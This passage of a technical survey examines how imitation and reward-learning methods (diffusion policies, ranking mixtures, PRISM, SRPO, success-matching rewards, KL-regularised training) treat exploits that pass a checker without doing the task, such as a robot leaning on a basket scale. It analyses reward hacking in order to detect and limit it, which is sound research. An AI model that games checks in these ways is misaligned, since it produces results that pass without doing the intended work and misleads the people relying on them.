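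Pan and colleagues also replaced the generative policy's action with the average of 64 samples. Averaging would cause a collision if the policy had learned two routes round an obstacle, but success fell only from 97 to 95 per cent on Push-T, where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, from 99 to 97 per cent in a kitchen task, and from 80 to 76 per cent in a precise insertion task. In another test, they removed variety from the demonstrations by recording them from a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation. The generative policies' lead shrank from 20 percentage points to 8. They attribute the lead mainly to noise during training, combined with computing the action in several steps that each receive a training signal. A two-step policy with both features, which is not trained to fit a distribution, performed about as well as the generative ones.

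They attribute the missing modes to sparse demonstrations. People make different choices, but seldom in nearly identical situations, so a policy can learn to switch between choices as the situation changes. In the kitchen task, regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as generative policies did. When the data contain two behaviours in exactly the same state, regression still produces an action between them. The failure in the steering example can therefore happen but is uncommon on standard benchmarks, which is consistent with what Datres and colleagues found.

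A success rate counts any solution that works, however, so it can't show whether a policy has kept more than one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*. They turned the block in Push-T exactly 180 degrees from its target, so that clockwise and anticlockwise pushes were equally good, and paired every demonstration with its mirror image. They then trained ten diffusion policies from different random seeds. On average, a policy used its favoured direction in 97.6 per cent of attempts, and eight of the ten never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The favoured direction varied from seed to seed.

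A formula that computed the refinement steps directly from the demonstrations produced both directions in roughly equal numbers, so the demonstrations did not cause the collapse. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to training that pairs each action sequence with unrelated noise. Similar noisy inputs then have opposite targets, the network learns a blend of the two, and a small imbalance can send nearly every sample in the same direction. They instead matched each action sequence in a training batch with noise close to it. This raised the share of the less common mode by a factor of 6.0 to 14.6 on three tasks with two modes. On two tasks with four modes, it recovered some that had disappeared.

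So an exploit can be much more or less common after imitation than it was in the demonstrations. A lawn route that 5 per cent of drivers took might vanish. If half the drivers had taken it, it might be the only route left, depending on the seed. The remedy uses no labels, so it would presumably restore a suppressed exploit as readily as a suppressed legitimate route.

Jia, An and colleagues (2026), in *MARS Policy*, argue that variety matters only at some moments of a task. In their navigation example, which has four possible routes, the demonstrations diverge at junctions and follow much the same path elsewhere. A deterministic policy tended to keep one route, and sometimes averaged the routes and hit an obstacle. Their policy estimates how much the demonstrations vary from the current point onwards and adds noise to match. In tests on real robots, its success rate was 16.67 per cent higher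 than that of a standard generative policy, and it took 83.2 per cent less time to compute an action. Their argument is compatible with the results of Pan and colleagues, since a benchmark with few junctions gives little advantage to a policy that can represent several routes.

### Several reward functions from rankings

A mixture over behaviour records what people did, so it cannot be used to judge a route that nobody drove. If each component is a reward function instead, the mixture describes what different people want, and each component can score new behaviour.

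Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so adding the banana may make other fruit fall. The top shelf has some space but holds cooked meals, and the bottom shelf has plenty of space but holds toys. People reasonably disagree about which shelf is best, so a single reward function fitted to everybody's answers may suit none of them.

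In their method, people rank sets of recorded robot trajectories, and the program does not know which group a ranking came from. Each group m has a reward function Rₘ, a weighted sum of known features of the trajectory, and supplies a share αₘ of the rankings. To produce a ranking, a person picks a favourite with probability proportional to exp(Rₘ), then picks again from what remains, and so on. This is the Plackett–Luce model. If someone gives A, B and C rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the order A, B, C is

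e²/(e² + e + 1) × e/(e + 1) ≈ 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

The probability of a ranking in the whole population is the average of such terms over the groups, weighted by αₘ.

Comparing two items at a time can hide groups with different preferences. Suppose that items A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for half the population, and 0, 1 and 2 for the other half. Each item then wins 50 per cent of the time in every pair, just as it would if everyone had no preference among the three. Full rankings separate the two cases, because the order A, B, C has a probability of 0.26 with the two opposed groups and 0.17 with no preference.

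Even full rankings must include enough items to identify the groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proved that rankings of 2k − 1 items or fewer do not always determine a mixture of k groups, so three items are too few for two groups. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) extended this to incomplete rankings. Pairs alone are not enough for two groups, but ranked lists of everyone's top three are, and so are rankings of four items. Building on the 2016 paper, Myers and colleagues show that rankings of K items determine M groups in all but exceptional cases if M ≤ ⌊(K − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and ! is the factorial. They therefore asked for rankings of six trajectories to separate two groups.

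*On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise comparisons determine a mixture of two groups for almost all possible rewards, if there are at least five items. The exceptions, such as the two exactly opposed camps, have measure zero, as a line does in a plane. But the proof assumes that people follow the model and that we know the exact probability for every pair, which would take unlimited data. Rankings remain more informative in practice because each one contains several choices by the same person.

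Myers and colleagues tested the method on two groups of simulated users. A model with two reward functions became more accurate as rankings arrived, while the typical error of a model with one stayed roughly constant. They also ran a study with 24 participants, in which each question about a simulated spacecraft came with an instruction to favour either a soft landing (with probability 0.6) or staying in the air as long as possible (0.4). The program did not see the instruction. It needed about 35 per cent fewer rankings when it chose which trajectories to ask about than when it asked at random. In a second study, with 26 people and the banana, the reduction was about 10 per cent.

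These studies measured how well the learned rewards predicted later rankings. A component that captured some people's preference for an exploit would score well if those people kept ranking the exploit highly. The shares αₘ are proportions of the data, like the weights in the steering mixture. The method also requires choosing the number of groups in advance, although Myers and colleagues suggest trying several values.

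### A reward model with several heads

*PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. Its reward model adds several small scoring units, called heads, to a fixed language model. For each answer, head k gives a mean score μₖ and a standard deviation σₖ, and a router weights the heads according to the prompt, so the reward is a mixture of Gaussians. Different heads should capture conflicting preferences, such as those for humour and for safety, and a large σₖ should mark a score as unreliable.

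The heads learn from pairwise comparisons. If the annotator preferred answer w to answer l, a head's probability for that choice is approximately

sigmoid((μ_w − μ_l) / √(1 + (π/8)(σ_w² + σ_l²))),

where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose the means differ by 2. If both standard deviations are 0.3, the lowest value the model allows, the probability is 0.87. If both are 5, the highest value, it is 0.61. The same square root also divides the training signal that reaches the means, so an uncertain head learns little from the pair. When an annotator's choice contradicts a head's scores, training raises σ. In a second stage, the heads stay fixed and the router learns how to weight them, partly from a small set of comparisons that state the criterion to apply.

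PRISM's gains in accuracy come largely from having more than one head. On RPR, a set of comparisons in which changing the criterion reverses which answer is preferred, PRISM predicted 83.2 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 65.9 per cent for a single score. A simple mixture with fixed weights reached 78.4 per cent, and MiCRo, an earlier mixture with a router, reached 82.2 per cent. On HelpSteer2, where the criteria conflict less, PRISM beat a single score by about three percentage points.

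Zhou and colleagues also used the reward to train three language models. With a single score, the models' win rate against a set of baseline answers, as judged by another language model, peaked early and then collapsed. With the full mixture, it stayed stable. They interpreted the collapse as reward hacking. The models trained with the mixture also scored higher on a separate benchmark, Arena-Hard, by 3.75 to 2.3, 6.55 to 4.05 and 20.2 to 19.1. This is reasonable evidence that a mixture is harder to exploit than a single score, but they did not trace the collapse to a particular exploit or find a head that had captured one.

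The uncertainty estimate would probably miss an exploit that annotators reward consistently. If they reliably choose padded answers, their choices don't contradict each other, and a head can learn to reward padding with a small σ. Zhou and colleagues named the eight heads only after training, by checking which qualities each predicted best. Two specialised in complexity and verbosity. A head that rewards length could reflect readers who want more detail or annotators who mistake length for quality, and the comparisons could be the same in both cases.

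### Exploit or minority preference?

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three sources of disagreement. When annotators choose answer A over answer B exactly half the time, they may all be choosing at random, or half of them may always prefer A and the other half always B. They may also all find the question unanswerable and pick an answer only because they have to. Saravanan and colleagues prove that anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference, which is the same in all three cases.

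Asking the same people twice helps distinguish random choices from firm disagreement, because people who choose at random contradict themselves half the time and members of two firm camps never do. Letting people abstain shows which questions are unanswerable. Saravanan and colleagues simulated a program that had to decide whether to average out the disagreement, personalise the answers or ask for more information. With anonymous choices alone, it did little better than chance. It reliably decided correctly only when it also had repeated answers and abstentions.

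In the steering example, having the five lawn drivers repeat the task would show whether they drove onto the lawn by mistake or on purpose. If they chose the lawn again, their preference would be stable, but the lawn would still be out of bounds. Saravanan and colleagues similarly caution that persistent disagreement does not always reflect a meaningful difference in values.

Comparisons are a poor record of how strongly users prefer one answer to another, which makes it hard to use strength as a guide instead of frequency. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) explains that the average reward across users can't be learned from anonymous comparisons. Suppose that 90 per cent of users prefer A to B by one unit of reward, and 10 per cent prefer B by five units. On average A is better by 0.4, and under the usual model of comparisons B wins 34.1 per cent of the time. If the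 minority's preference doubles to ten units, B becomes better on average by 0.1, but its share of wins rises only to 34.2 per cent. Direct preference optimisation, a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, would favour A in both cases because it in effect ranks answers by how often they win. An urgent need of a few users can therefore look much like a mild quirk, or like an error by a few annotators.

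Telling an exploit from a minority preference requires information about the true reward. In the steering example, a map of the forbidden areas would be enough. When the data are human judgements, one option is to show people what they missed and ask again. The judges who approved the robot hand's faked grasp would presumably change their minds after seeing it from the side, whereas someone who wants the banana on the toy shelf would probably still want it there. This test fails when people knowingly want what the designer forbids. If the lawn drivers sincerely prefer the lawn, their component is both a minority preference and an exploit. Whether to keep it depends on whose wishes the designer wants the vehicle to follow, which can't be learned from the demonstrations.

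## Rewards that measure distance to the nearest group of successes

A robot that practises alone can use its own successful attempts as examples, so nobody has to demonstrate every route. SRPO (self-referential policy optimisation), which Fei and colleagues tested on the soup and cream cheese task, does this to train models that take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. Nobody inspects the successes before SRPO uses them as its reference. Because robot attempts are slow and expensive, SRPO also learns from failures, through the partial reward described earlier.

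### How a failed attempt earns partial reward

Each round has five steps.

1. The robot makes eight attempts in each group, and the simulator labels every attempt a success or a failure.
2. V-JEPA 2, a neural network trained on a large amount of video, turns the recording of each attempt into a list of numbers. Recordings in which similar things happen should get similar lists.
3. A clustering program called DBSCAN sorts the successes into groups, and the average of each group becomes its centre.
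4. For each failure i, the program calculates dᵢ, the squared distance to the nearest centre.
5. A success earns 1. A failure earns 0.8 × sigmoid(−(dᵢ − d̄)/σ), where d̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances over all failures.

The printed formula omits the minus sign, but according to the accompanying text, a smaller distance earns a larger reward. A failure at the average distance earns 0.4, one a standard deviation closer earns 0.58, and one a standard deviation further away earns 0.22. The weight of 0.8 came from an experiment with five values, where it did best. A weight of 0, which leaves only pass or fail, did worst, followed by 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

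The reward for a failure depends on how it compares with the other failures. siiRL's *SRPO Code Implementation Explained* describes a version of the method where this dependence is even stronger, implemented in siiRL, the software framework that Fei and colleagues used. This version caps partial reward at 0.6 and rescales the distances so that the closest failure always earns 0.596 and the furthest 0.004. If the only accepted run is a robot leaning on the basket, the failure most like leaning gets nearly the full partial reward, even if the resemblance is slight.

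Training then compares each reward with the average of its group. Suppose one attempt in eight passes, earning 1, and the seven failures earn 0.4 on average. The group's average is (1 + 7 × 0.4)/8 = 0.475, so training makes any failure that scored above 0.475 more frequent. Under a pass-or-fail reward, the average would be 0.125 and training would discourage all seven failures. Partial reward can therefore promote a failed attempt when successes are rare. If seven of the eight pass, the one failure scores below average however close it came to passing, and partial reward only makes training discourage it less.

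The first successes matter a lot. In siiRL's version, failures earn nothing until some attempt at the task passes, and if only one passes, it becomes the sole reference for scoring the failures. On the longest tasks, Fei and colleagues' starting model succeeded only 17.3 per cent of the time. If the first run to pass such a task were an exploit, the program would score honest failures by how closely they resembled it.

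### How DBSCAN forms groups

DBSCAN, which Martin Ester and three colleagues published in 1996, groups points that lie close together. It has two settings, a radius and a minimum number of points. A point is a core point if at least the minimum number of points, including itself, lie within the radius. Core points within the radius of each other belong to the same group, and so do any other points within the radius of a core point. Unlike the mixture fitting used for the steering example, DBSCAN doesn't require the number of groups in advance, and it labels the remaining points as noise instead of assigning them to a group.

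A success that DBSCAN labels as noise still earns a reward of 1. It only stops serving as a reference for failures.

DBSCAN uses one radius for every group, so it works badly when some groups are much denser than others. This could favour an exploit. Neither item moves when the robot leans on the basket, so ten leaning recordings would probably look more alike than ten soup-first recordings, in which the arm reaches and grasps a little differently each time. With a small radius, the leaning runs could form the only group, and DBSCAN would label the genuine successes as noise.

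A radius is also hard to choose when each point consists of many numbers. siiRL's version first rescales each number to have a standard deviation of 1 across the successes, then uses a radius of 0.5 and a minimum of two points. If each list has 1,000 numbers, two typical successes are about √(2 × 1,000) ≈ 45 apart after rescaling. When there are exactly two successes, they are always about 63 apart, however similar they were before rescaling. A radius of 0.5 would then join only nearly identical recordings. When no group forms, the code uses the average of all successes as the only centre, so with these settings it may often rely on the single blended reference that grouping was meant to avoid.

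### Six successes at 0 and two at 10

A one-dimensional example shows the effect of grouping successes. Suppose each attempt's recording is represented by a point on a line, with six successes at 0 and two at 10. The mean of the successes is 2.5. Two failures, at 1 and 9, are 1.5 and 6.5 from that mean, although each is only 1 from the nearest success. A third failure, at 5, is 5 from every success.

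With a radius of 1 and a minimum of two points, DBSCAN finds two groups, centred at 0 and 10. If the minimum is three, it treats the pair at 10 as noise and only the centre at 0 remains. The table gives the partial rewards under SRPO's formula.

| Reference | Failure at 1 | Failure at 5 | Failure at 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all successes, 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Centres at 0 and 10 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
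| Centre at 0 only | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

The overall mean rewards the useless compromise at 5 almost as much as the near miss at 1, and it marks down the near miss at 9. Grouping the successes corrects both errors. As with the basket, the formula uses only the positions, so the failure at 9 gets the same reward whether the pair at 10 is a rare good strategy or an exploit.

Raising the minimum to three removes this help in both cases. This protects against a rare exploit but also holds back a rare good strategy, which is likely to need the help most while it is new. The protection would also stop working if the rounds of practice grew, because the minimum is a fixed number of attempts. A round four times as large, with the same proportions, would have eight successes at 10, easily enough to form a group. A minimum group size rejects an attempt only for being uncommon, whereas a safety veto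 can reject it because of how it passed.

### Why group successes at all?

Fei and colleagues use group centres partly to match each failure with the strategy it most resembles, and partly because individual successes contain mistakes. For example, a gripper may drift away from an object before grasping it. If the program compared failures with that one recording, a failure that drifted in the same way would get too much credit. Averaging over a group gives a cleaner example of the strategy.

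They tested the second reason by measuring distance to the nearest single success instead of the nearest centre. Early in training this worked about as well as the full method, but later it fell increasingly behind. Their explanation is that there are few successes to group at first, but later they become numerous and varied.

However, this experiment doesn't test the first reason, keeping different strategies apart. Comparing each run with its nearest single success also does that, because a failed cream-cheese-first run is still compared with a successful cream-cheese-first run. In the example above, this gives exactly the same rewards as using the two centres. Testing whether keeping strategies apart matters would require a comparison with one average over all successes. The result is good evidence for averaging similar runs but only indirect evidence for keeping different ones apart.

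Another experiment replaced the robot's own successes with a fixed set of 50 expert recordings per task. This version learned slightly more slowly than SRPO at first, but much faster than GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. It then levelled off, and its result was still worse than SRPO's after nearly 1.4 times as many training steps. Fei and colleagues conclude that fixed examples can't provide a good measure of progress once the robot has found its own ways of doing the task.

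Experts can keep exploits out of a fixed reference set, but the set also lacks any good strategy that the experts didn't use. A reference set that updates itself can add new strategies, but the same updates also add new exploits.

The starting model, trained on one demonstration per task, succeeded in 48.9 per cent of attempts, averaged over four sets of ten LIBERO tasks. SRPO raised this to 99.2 per cent, and raised success on the longest tasks from 17.3 to 98.6 per cent. The same kind of model trained on all the demonstrations reached 91.0 per cent. Partial reward can't explain the whole increase, since two earlier methods with pass-or-fail rewards had reached 96.9 and 98.0 per cent, although their set-ups differed. SRPO's advantage in speed is clearer, because it improved faster than GRPO in direct comparisons, especially on long tasks.

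The choice of video representation also mattered. Training was very slow when the reward compared raw pixels, and success levelled off at around 85 per cent when it used ImageBind, a general-purpose model not built for robotics. V-JEPA 2 also separated successes from failures much more clearly in a set of 700 successful and 300 failed recordings. People had chosen those successes for their steady progress towards the goal, so the comparison can't show where an accepted exploit would fall relative to the two groups.

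SRPO also produced new behaviour. Plots of the gripper's path, including on the soup and cream cheese task, show the trained model approaching objects along routes and grasping them at points that were not in its single demonstration. So rewarding resemblance to past successes does not necessarily prevent discovery. But Fei and colleagues compared the spread of movements only with that of a model trained on demonstrations, so the plots can't separate the effect of grouping from the effect of practice.

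### Rewarding steps that successes have in common

A reward can also recognise several kinds of success without forming groups. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, score individual steps. An action earns a bonus if it was more common at that point in successful attempts than in failed ones, and a penalty if it was less common. The reward for taking action a in state s at step h is

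r(s, a) = r_out(s) + λ · clip_β( ln( w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a) ) ).

Here r_out is the outcome reward, 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. The terms w⁺ and w⁻ are the shares of successful and failed attempts that were in state s and took action a at step h. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, and λ scales the bonus. If no successful attempt took the step, the logarithm counts as minus infinity, so the clip sets it to −β.

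Real states are too varied to count, so a neural network is trained to tell steps in successful attempts from steps in failed ones. If the network gives a step a probability f of coming from a success, then f/(1 − f) estimates the ratio. After each attempt, the program adds the recording to the successes or the failures and updates the network.

On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, where the starting policy succeeded between 1 and 55 per cent of the time, the method raised average success above 80 per cent, faster than the other rewards tested. In three tasks that involved moving an object from a counter to a cabinet, it reached about 90 per cent, while the alternatives brought no improvement. It also roughly halved the practice that π₀, a large robot model, needed to reach 90 per cent on four tasks. On a real robot arm, where a person supplied the outcome reward, it exceeded 80 per cent on all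 three tasks tested.

As in SRPO, updating the set of successes helped. A version whose only positive examples were successes from the first few attempts did worse on the simulated kitchen tasks. Information from failures helped too. When Tsao and colleagues mixed successes into the set of failures, the robot learned more slowly.

Using failures changes which successes the reward favours. In the basket example, the successes were 60 soup-first, 30 cream-cheese-first and 10 leaning runs. The example could also include 100 failures, made up of 65 soup-first runs, 34 cream-cheese-first runs and one run that leaned too lightly. Soup-first and cream-cheese-first attempts often fail because they involve more handling than leaning does.

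| First move | Share of successes | Share of failures | Logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the soup | 0.60 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Towards the cream cheese | 0.30 | 0.34 | −0.13 |
| Onto the rim | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |

The rarest successful behaviour gets by far the largest bonus, because a robot that moves onto the rim nearly always passes. In SRPO, how common a group is makes no difference once the group exists, but this reward favours reliable behaviour. Exploits are often reliable because they skip the difficult part of the task, though a legitimate alternative that seldom fails would benefit in the same way.

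### A guarantee that also covers exploits

Extra rewards for progress can distract an agent from its goal, as when the StarCraft agents let their enemies' shields recover. Tsao and colleagues prove that under certain conditions their bonus can't do this, because any policy that maximises the new reward also maximises the outcome reward, for any positive λ and β and any collection of past attempts.

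The theorem assumes a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result, although the starting state may be random. The states and actions must be countable, and w⁺ and w⁻ must come from actual counts. The theorem also assumes that an attempt earns the outcome reward only once and then moves to a final state that no failed attempt can reach.

The proof uses dead ends, which are states from which the agent can no longer succeed in the time left. No past success can have passed through a dead end, so every remaining step there gets the lowest possible bonus, −λβ. From any other state, some route still leads to success, with an outcome reward of 1 and a bonus of at least −λβ per step. Its total reward is therefore at least 1 higher than that of entering a dead end, so the best policy never enters one and must have succeeded by the last step.

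This argument holds for any definition of "success". If the outcome reward comes from the scale under the basket, a robot that produces the right weight by leaning counts as successful. The theorem then guarantees that the best policy under the new reward makes the scale register the right weight, but not that it puts the soup or the cream cheese in the basket. The new reward preserves the outcome reward's optimum, including any exploit that the outcome reward accepts.

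The bonus can also determine whether an exploit or honest behaviour scores higher. All three ways of passing the scale earn an outcome reward of 1, so each is optimal if the robot carries it out without error. The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the new reward is one of these optimal policies, but not that all of them remain best. If the three routes take the same number of steps and earn the same bonuses after the first move, leaning scores about 0.12 more than putting the soup in first when λ = 0.05, the value used for the simulated kitchen tasks. Always leaning is then the only best policy, which is consistent with the theorem.

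A more general reason is that, without the clip, the average bonus at each step equals λ times the KL divergence of the policy's behaviour from past failures, minus λ times its divergence from past successes. The divergence from successes is the reverse KL, so the policy can settle on a single mode. The divergence from failures pushes the policy away from modes in which failures are common. Together they favour the mode with the fewest failures, which may be a good strategy or an exploit.

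The theorem assumes a deterministic environment. In an environment with some randomness, an attempt may succeed by luck, and the bonus may then encourage a risky step. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and point to their results on a real robot, where the theorem doesn't strictly apply. The theorem also assumes exact counts, which a neural network only estimates. Finally, it treats the outcome reward as a fixed function of the state. A person who occasionally passes a failed attempt by mistake would violate this assumption, so the guarantee covers such errors less well than it covers a consistent exploit, such as leaning on a scale that accepts every properly executed lean.

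### The quickest route to any success

Distance can also mean the time remaining before success. In *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this measure to decide which parts of a recording a robot should imitate. A successful recording may contain hesitations and detours, and a failed one may contain good recoveries.

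Their program turns the recordings into a network of states, taking one state every 15 frames. It links each state to the next one in the same recording, and it links states from different recordings if they look alike from three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both. It then joins the final state of every successful recording to one shared endpoint and searches backwards to find the shortest path from each state to that endpoint. A stretch of 30 frames, or one second, gets more weight in training if it shortens the remaining path. It gets zero weight if it doesn't shorten the path or if the path gets noticeably longer along the way.

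In one of the four tasks, the robot has to insert a black part into a white socket, and it can succeed by grasping the part from the left or the right. Li and colleagues found that the final states of successful attempts formed two distinct clusters, one for each grasp. Both clusters lead to the shared endpoint, so the program measures the distance to the nearer success, and nobody has to specify the two grasps in advance. Clusters have no minimum size, so a single accepted recording is enough to create a new destination.

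The method reached a 91 per cent success rate after a few rounds of training. One robot model's success rate at inserting a graphics card rose from 0 to 92 per cent in three rounds, compared with 63 per cent when it imitated all the recorded behaviour equally.

An exploit that is also a shortcut could do more harm here than in SRPO. Suppose that one accepted recording shows a robot leaning on the basket and passing after 60 frames, and another shows it loading both items and passing after 300. Both begin with the gripper above the basket, so the program links their first states, which adds up to 15 frames to a path that crosses between them. The shortest path from the start of the loading recording therefore goes through the leaning recording and is at most 75 frames long. After the robot has reached for the soup for one second, its shortest path is 270 frames. Because the path has become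 longer, the program gives that second a weight of zero. Later parts of the loading recording still count, but the robot no longer learns how to begin loading the items.

Two honest strategies can conflict in the same way if they start from similar states and one takes much longer. The left and right grasps probably avoid this problem because neither is much shorter than the other. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a shorter path is not necessarily safer or more robust, since their distances do not account for force or collision risk. They also warn that two states can look alike even though no physical route connects them, which creates a false shortcut. Without the check on the gripper, 15.8 per cent of the links between similar states joined an open gripper to a closed one.

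*Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach to length. Its method compares the steps of a failed attempt with those of the longest success in its group. A step in the failed attempt earns credit if its text closely matches a step in the success. Each step in the success can give credit only once, so an agent can't earn more by repeating itself. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the method raised a small language model's success rate from 86.7 to 93.7 per cent. Using the shortest success instead gave 91.7 per cent, but results varied enough between training runs that this difference may be due to chance.

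Xu and colleagues suggest that a long success gives a failure more intermediate steps to match. Using a long success as the reference would also exclude a quick exploit, such as leaning, whenever an honest success took longer. But a slow exploit would become the only reference for every failure in the group. They caution that a step may resemble part of a success and still be irrelevant or harmful in its own context. In preliminary experiments on mathematics and code, the method did not clearly improve results, which they attribute to a similarity measure too coarse to tell a correct step from a subtly wrong one. The difference between an exploit and an honest solution in a program can be just as subtle.

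### No tests with flawed success labels

Fei and colleagues, Tsao and colleagues, and Li and colleagues all treated their success labels as correct. None added a known exploit to the successes and measured whether the reward made that exploit more common. Predictions about how these rewards would treat an exploit therefore come from the reward formulas and have no direct experimental support in these papers.

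High success rates can't fill this gap. On LIBERO, the same kind of goal test supplies SRPO's rewards and determines its final score, so a policy that exploited the test would count as successful in both training and evaluation. The pot that passed while lying on its side shows that such a test can accept a poor result. SRPO also raised performance on LIBERO-Plus from 19.4 to 59.6 per cent without training on that benchmark's changes to the camera, lighting, layout and other conditions. This makes it less likely that the model relied on a trick that works only under the original conditions, but it wouldn't expose an exploit that still works under the changed ones.

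The real-robot experiments give somewhat better evidence that the robots did the intended work. Li and colleagues required a memory stick to be fully inserted with its latch locked, and screws to turn by 90 degrees, which would be hard to fake. But such strict criteria make exploits rare, so these experiments can't show what the rewards do when an exploit meets the criteria.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could loosen a LIBERO goal test so that it also accepted one known exploit, then train separate copies of the same starting model with a pass-or-fail reward, a reward based on distance to the average of all successes, and a reward based on distance to the nearest of several group centres. The original goal test would identify the exploits among the accepted attempts, and comparing their share across the three copies would show whether grouping made a difference.

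## How the training objective sets the exploit's share

SRPO uses its groups of successes to set the rewards for failed attempts, but every success gets a reward of 1, whichever group it belongs to. We therefore can't predict from the groups alone how often each successful strategy will appear after training. That also depends on the rest of the training objective, especially the KL penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point.

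We can calculate the effect exactly if we assume that training finds the best possible policy for its objective. Real training departs from this ideal, sometimes by a lot, but we can use the ideal as a baseline to measure how far.

Suppose a model starts out using a common good solution in 60 per cent of its attempts at a task, a rare good one in 4 per cent and an exploit in 1 per cent, and fails in the other 35 per cent. The checker accepts the first three, which make up 65 per cent of attempts, so the exploit's share of accepted attempts is 1/65, or about 1.5 per cent. For now, all attempts that use the same strategy count as the same output.

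### The best policy under a KL penalty

KL-regularised training looks for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where the sums run over all outputs y, r is the reward and π_ref is the reference policy. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the best policy in three steps.

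1. Write r(y) as β ln exp(r(y)/β) and move it inside the other logarithm. This gives J(π) = −β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].
2. The terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing each by Z turns them into a probability distribution, π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
3. Substituting π* gives J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy.

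Each output's final probability is therefore its reference probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. For two outputs a and b, the rescaling cancels and leaves the odds

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Only the starting odds and the difference in reward matter, and a small β magnifies that difference.

### Equal rewards preserve the exploit share

If every pass earns 1, any two accepted outputs get the same reward, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference policy. In the example, the exploit therefore makes up 1.5 per cent of accepted outputs for every β. Lowering β only moves probability from the failures to the three accepted strategies, in proportion to their existing shares. The policy passes 83 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99 per cent at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches what Dymetman (2026), in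 *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with its failures removed and everything else scaled up in proportion. In that limit, the common solution has 92.3 per cent of the probability, the rare one 6.2 per cent and the exploit 1.5 per cent.

At the optimum, SRPO's groups would therefore not change the exploit share, and partial reward makes little difference. In the earlier example with successes at 0 and 10, grouping raised one failure's reward from 0.16 to 0.54. At β = 0.05, even the higher reward multiplies that failure's probability by only about a ten-thousandth of the factor for a success. Grouping could affect the exploit share only through the course that training takes, for instance if partial reward guides a robot to an exploit it would otherwise have been very unlikely to find.

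The reward from Tsao and colleagues works differently because it can give two successful attempts different bonuses. In the basket example, leaning scored about 0.12 more than putting the soup in first. If a designer combined that reward with a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the odds of leaning rather than putting the soup in first would rise about elevenfold.

The constant share applies to each task separately. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) point out that a share pooled over many tasks can change even at the exact optimum. Suppose the model also attempts a harder task, on which it finds a good solution 1 per cent of the time, finds an exploit 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise fails. Before training, with equal numbers of attempts at both tasks, exploits make up 2 of every 67 accepted outputs, or 3 per cent. If training removes all failures, the exploit share is still 1.5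 per cent on the first task and 50 per cent on the second, but the pooled share rises to 26 per cent because the hard task now contributes as many accepted outputs as the easy one. Users would therefore encounter far more exploits than before, but a developer who looks only at the pooled figure could wrongly conclude that training had favoured exploits within each task.

### A small lead in reward can be decisive

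Now suppose the exploit scores 1.0 and both good solutions score 0.9. At β = 0.05, the lead of 0.1 multiplies the exploit's odds relative to either good solution by e² ≈ 7.4. At β = 0.01, it multiplies them by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The table shows the exploit's resulting share in this case and when it scores 0.1 less than the good solutions.

| β | All three score 1 | Exploit 1.0, good solutions 0.9 | Exploit 0.9, good solutions 1.0 |
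|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| 0.05 | 1.5% | 10.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 1.5% | 69.9% | 0.01% |
| 0.01 | 1.5% | 99.7% | below 0.001% |

An exploit can easily have such a lead. In CoastRunners, the circling boat scored 20 per cent more than human players. A pass-or-fail reward can also produce a lead, because the objective depends only on the average reward. The middle column therefore also covers the earlier case, in which leaning always passes and honest loading passes nine times in ten.

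Judging by the last column, a small deduction would be enough to suppress an exploit, provided someone can identify it. But the formula also suppresses a legitimate alternative that is slightly less reliable. If the rare good solution scores 0.9 while the other two strategies score 1.0, its share falls from 6.2 to 0.9 per cent at β = 0.05.

The table also shows the drawback of making β very small. Dymetman suggests choosing the desired pass rate first and working out β from it. With pass-or-fail rewards, the odds of passing are the reference policy's odds times exp(1/β), so a pass rate of 99 per cent in the example requires β ≈ 0.25. If the exploit has a lead of 0.1, that β gives a pass rate of 98.6 per cent and an exploit share of only 2.3 per cent. Lowering β to 0.01 would add the last 1.4 percentage points to the pass rate, but nearly every pass would then be an exploit.

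### A fixed limit on how much any output can grow

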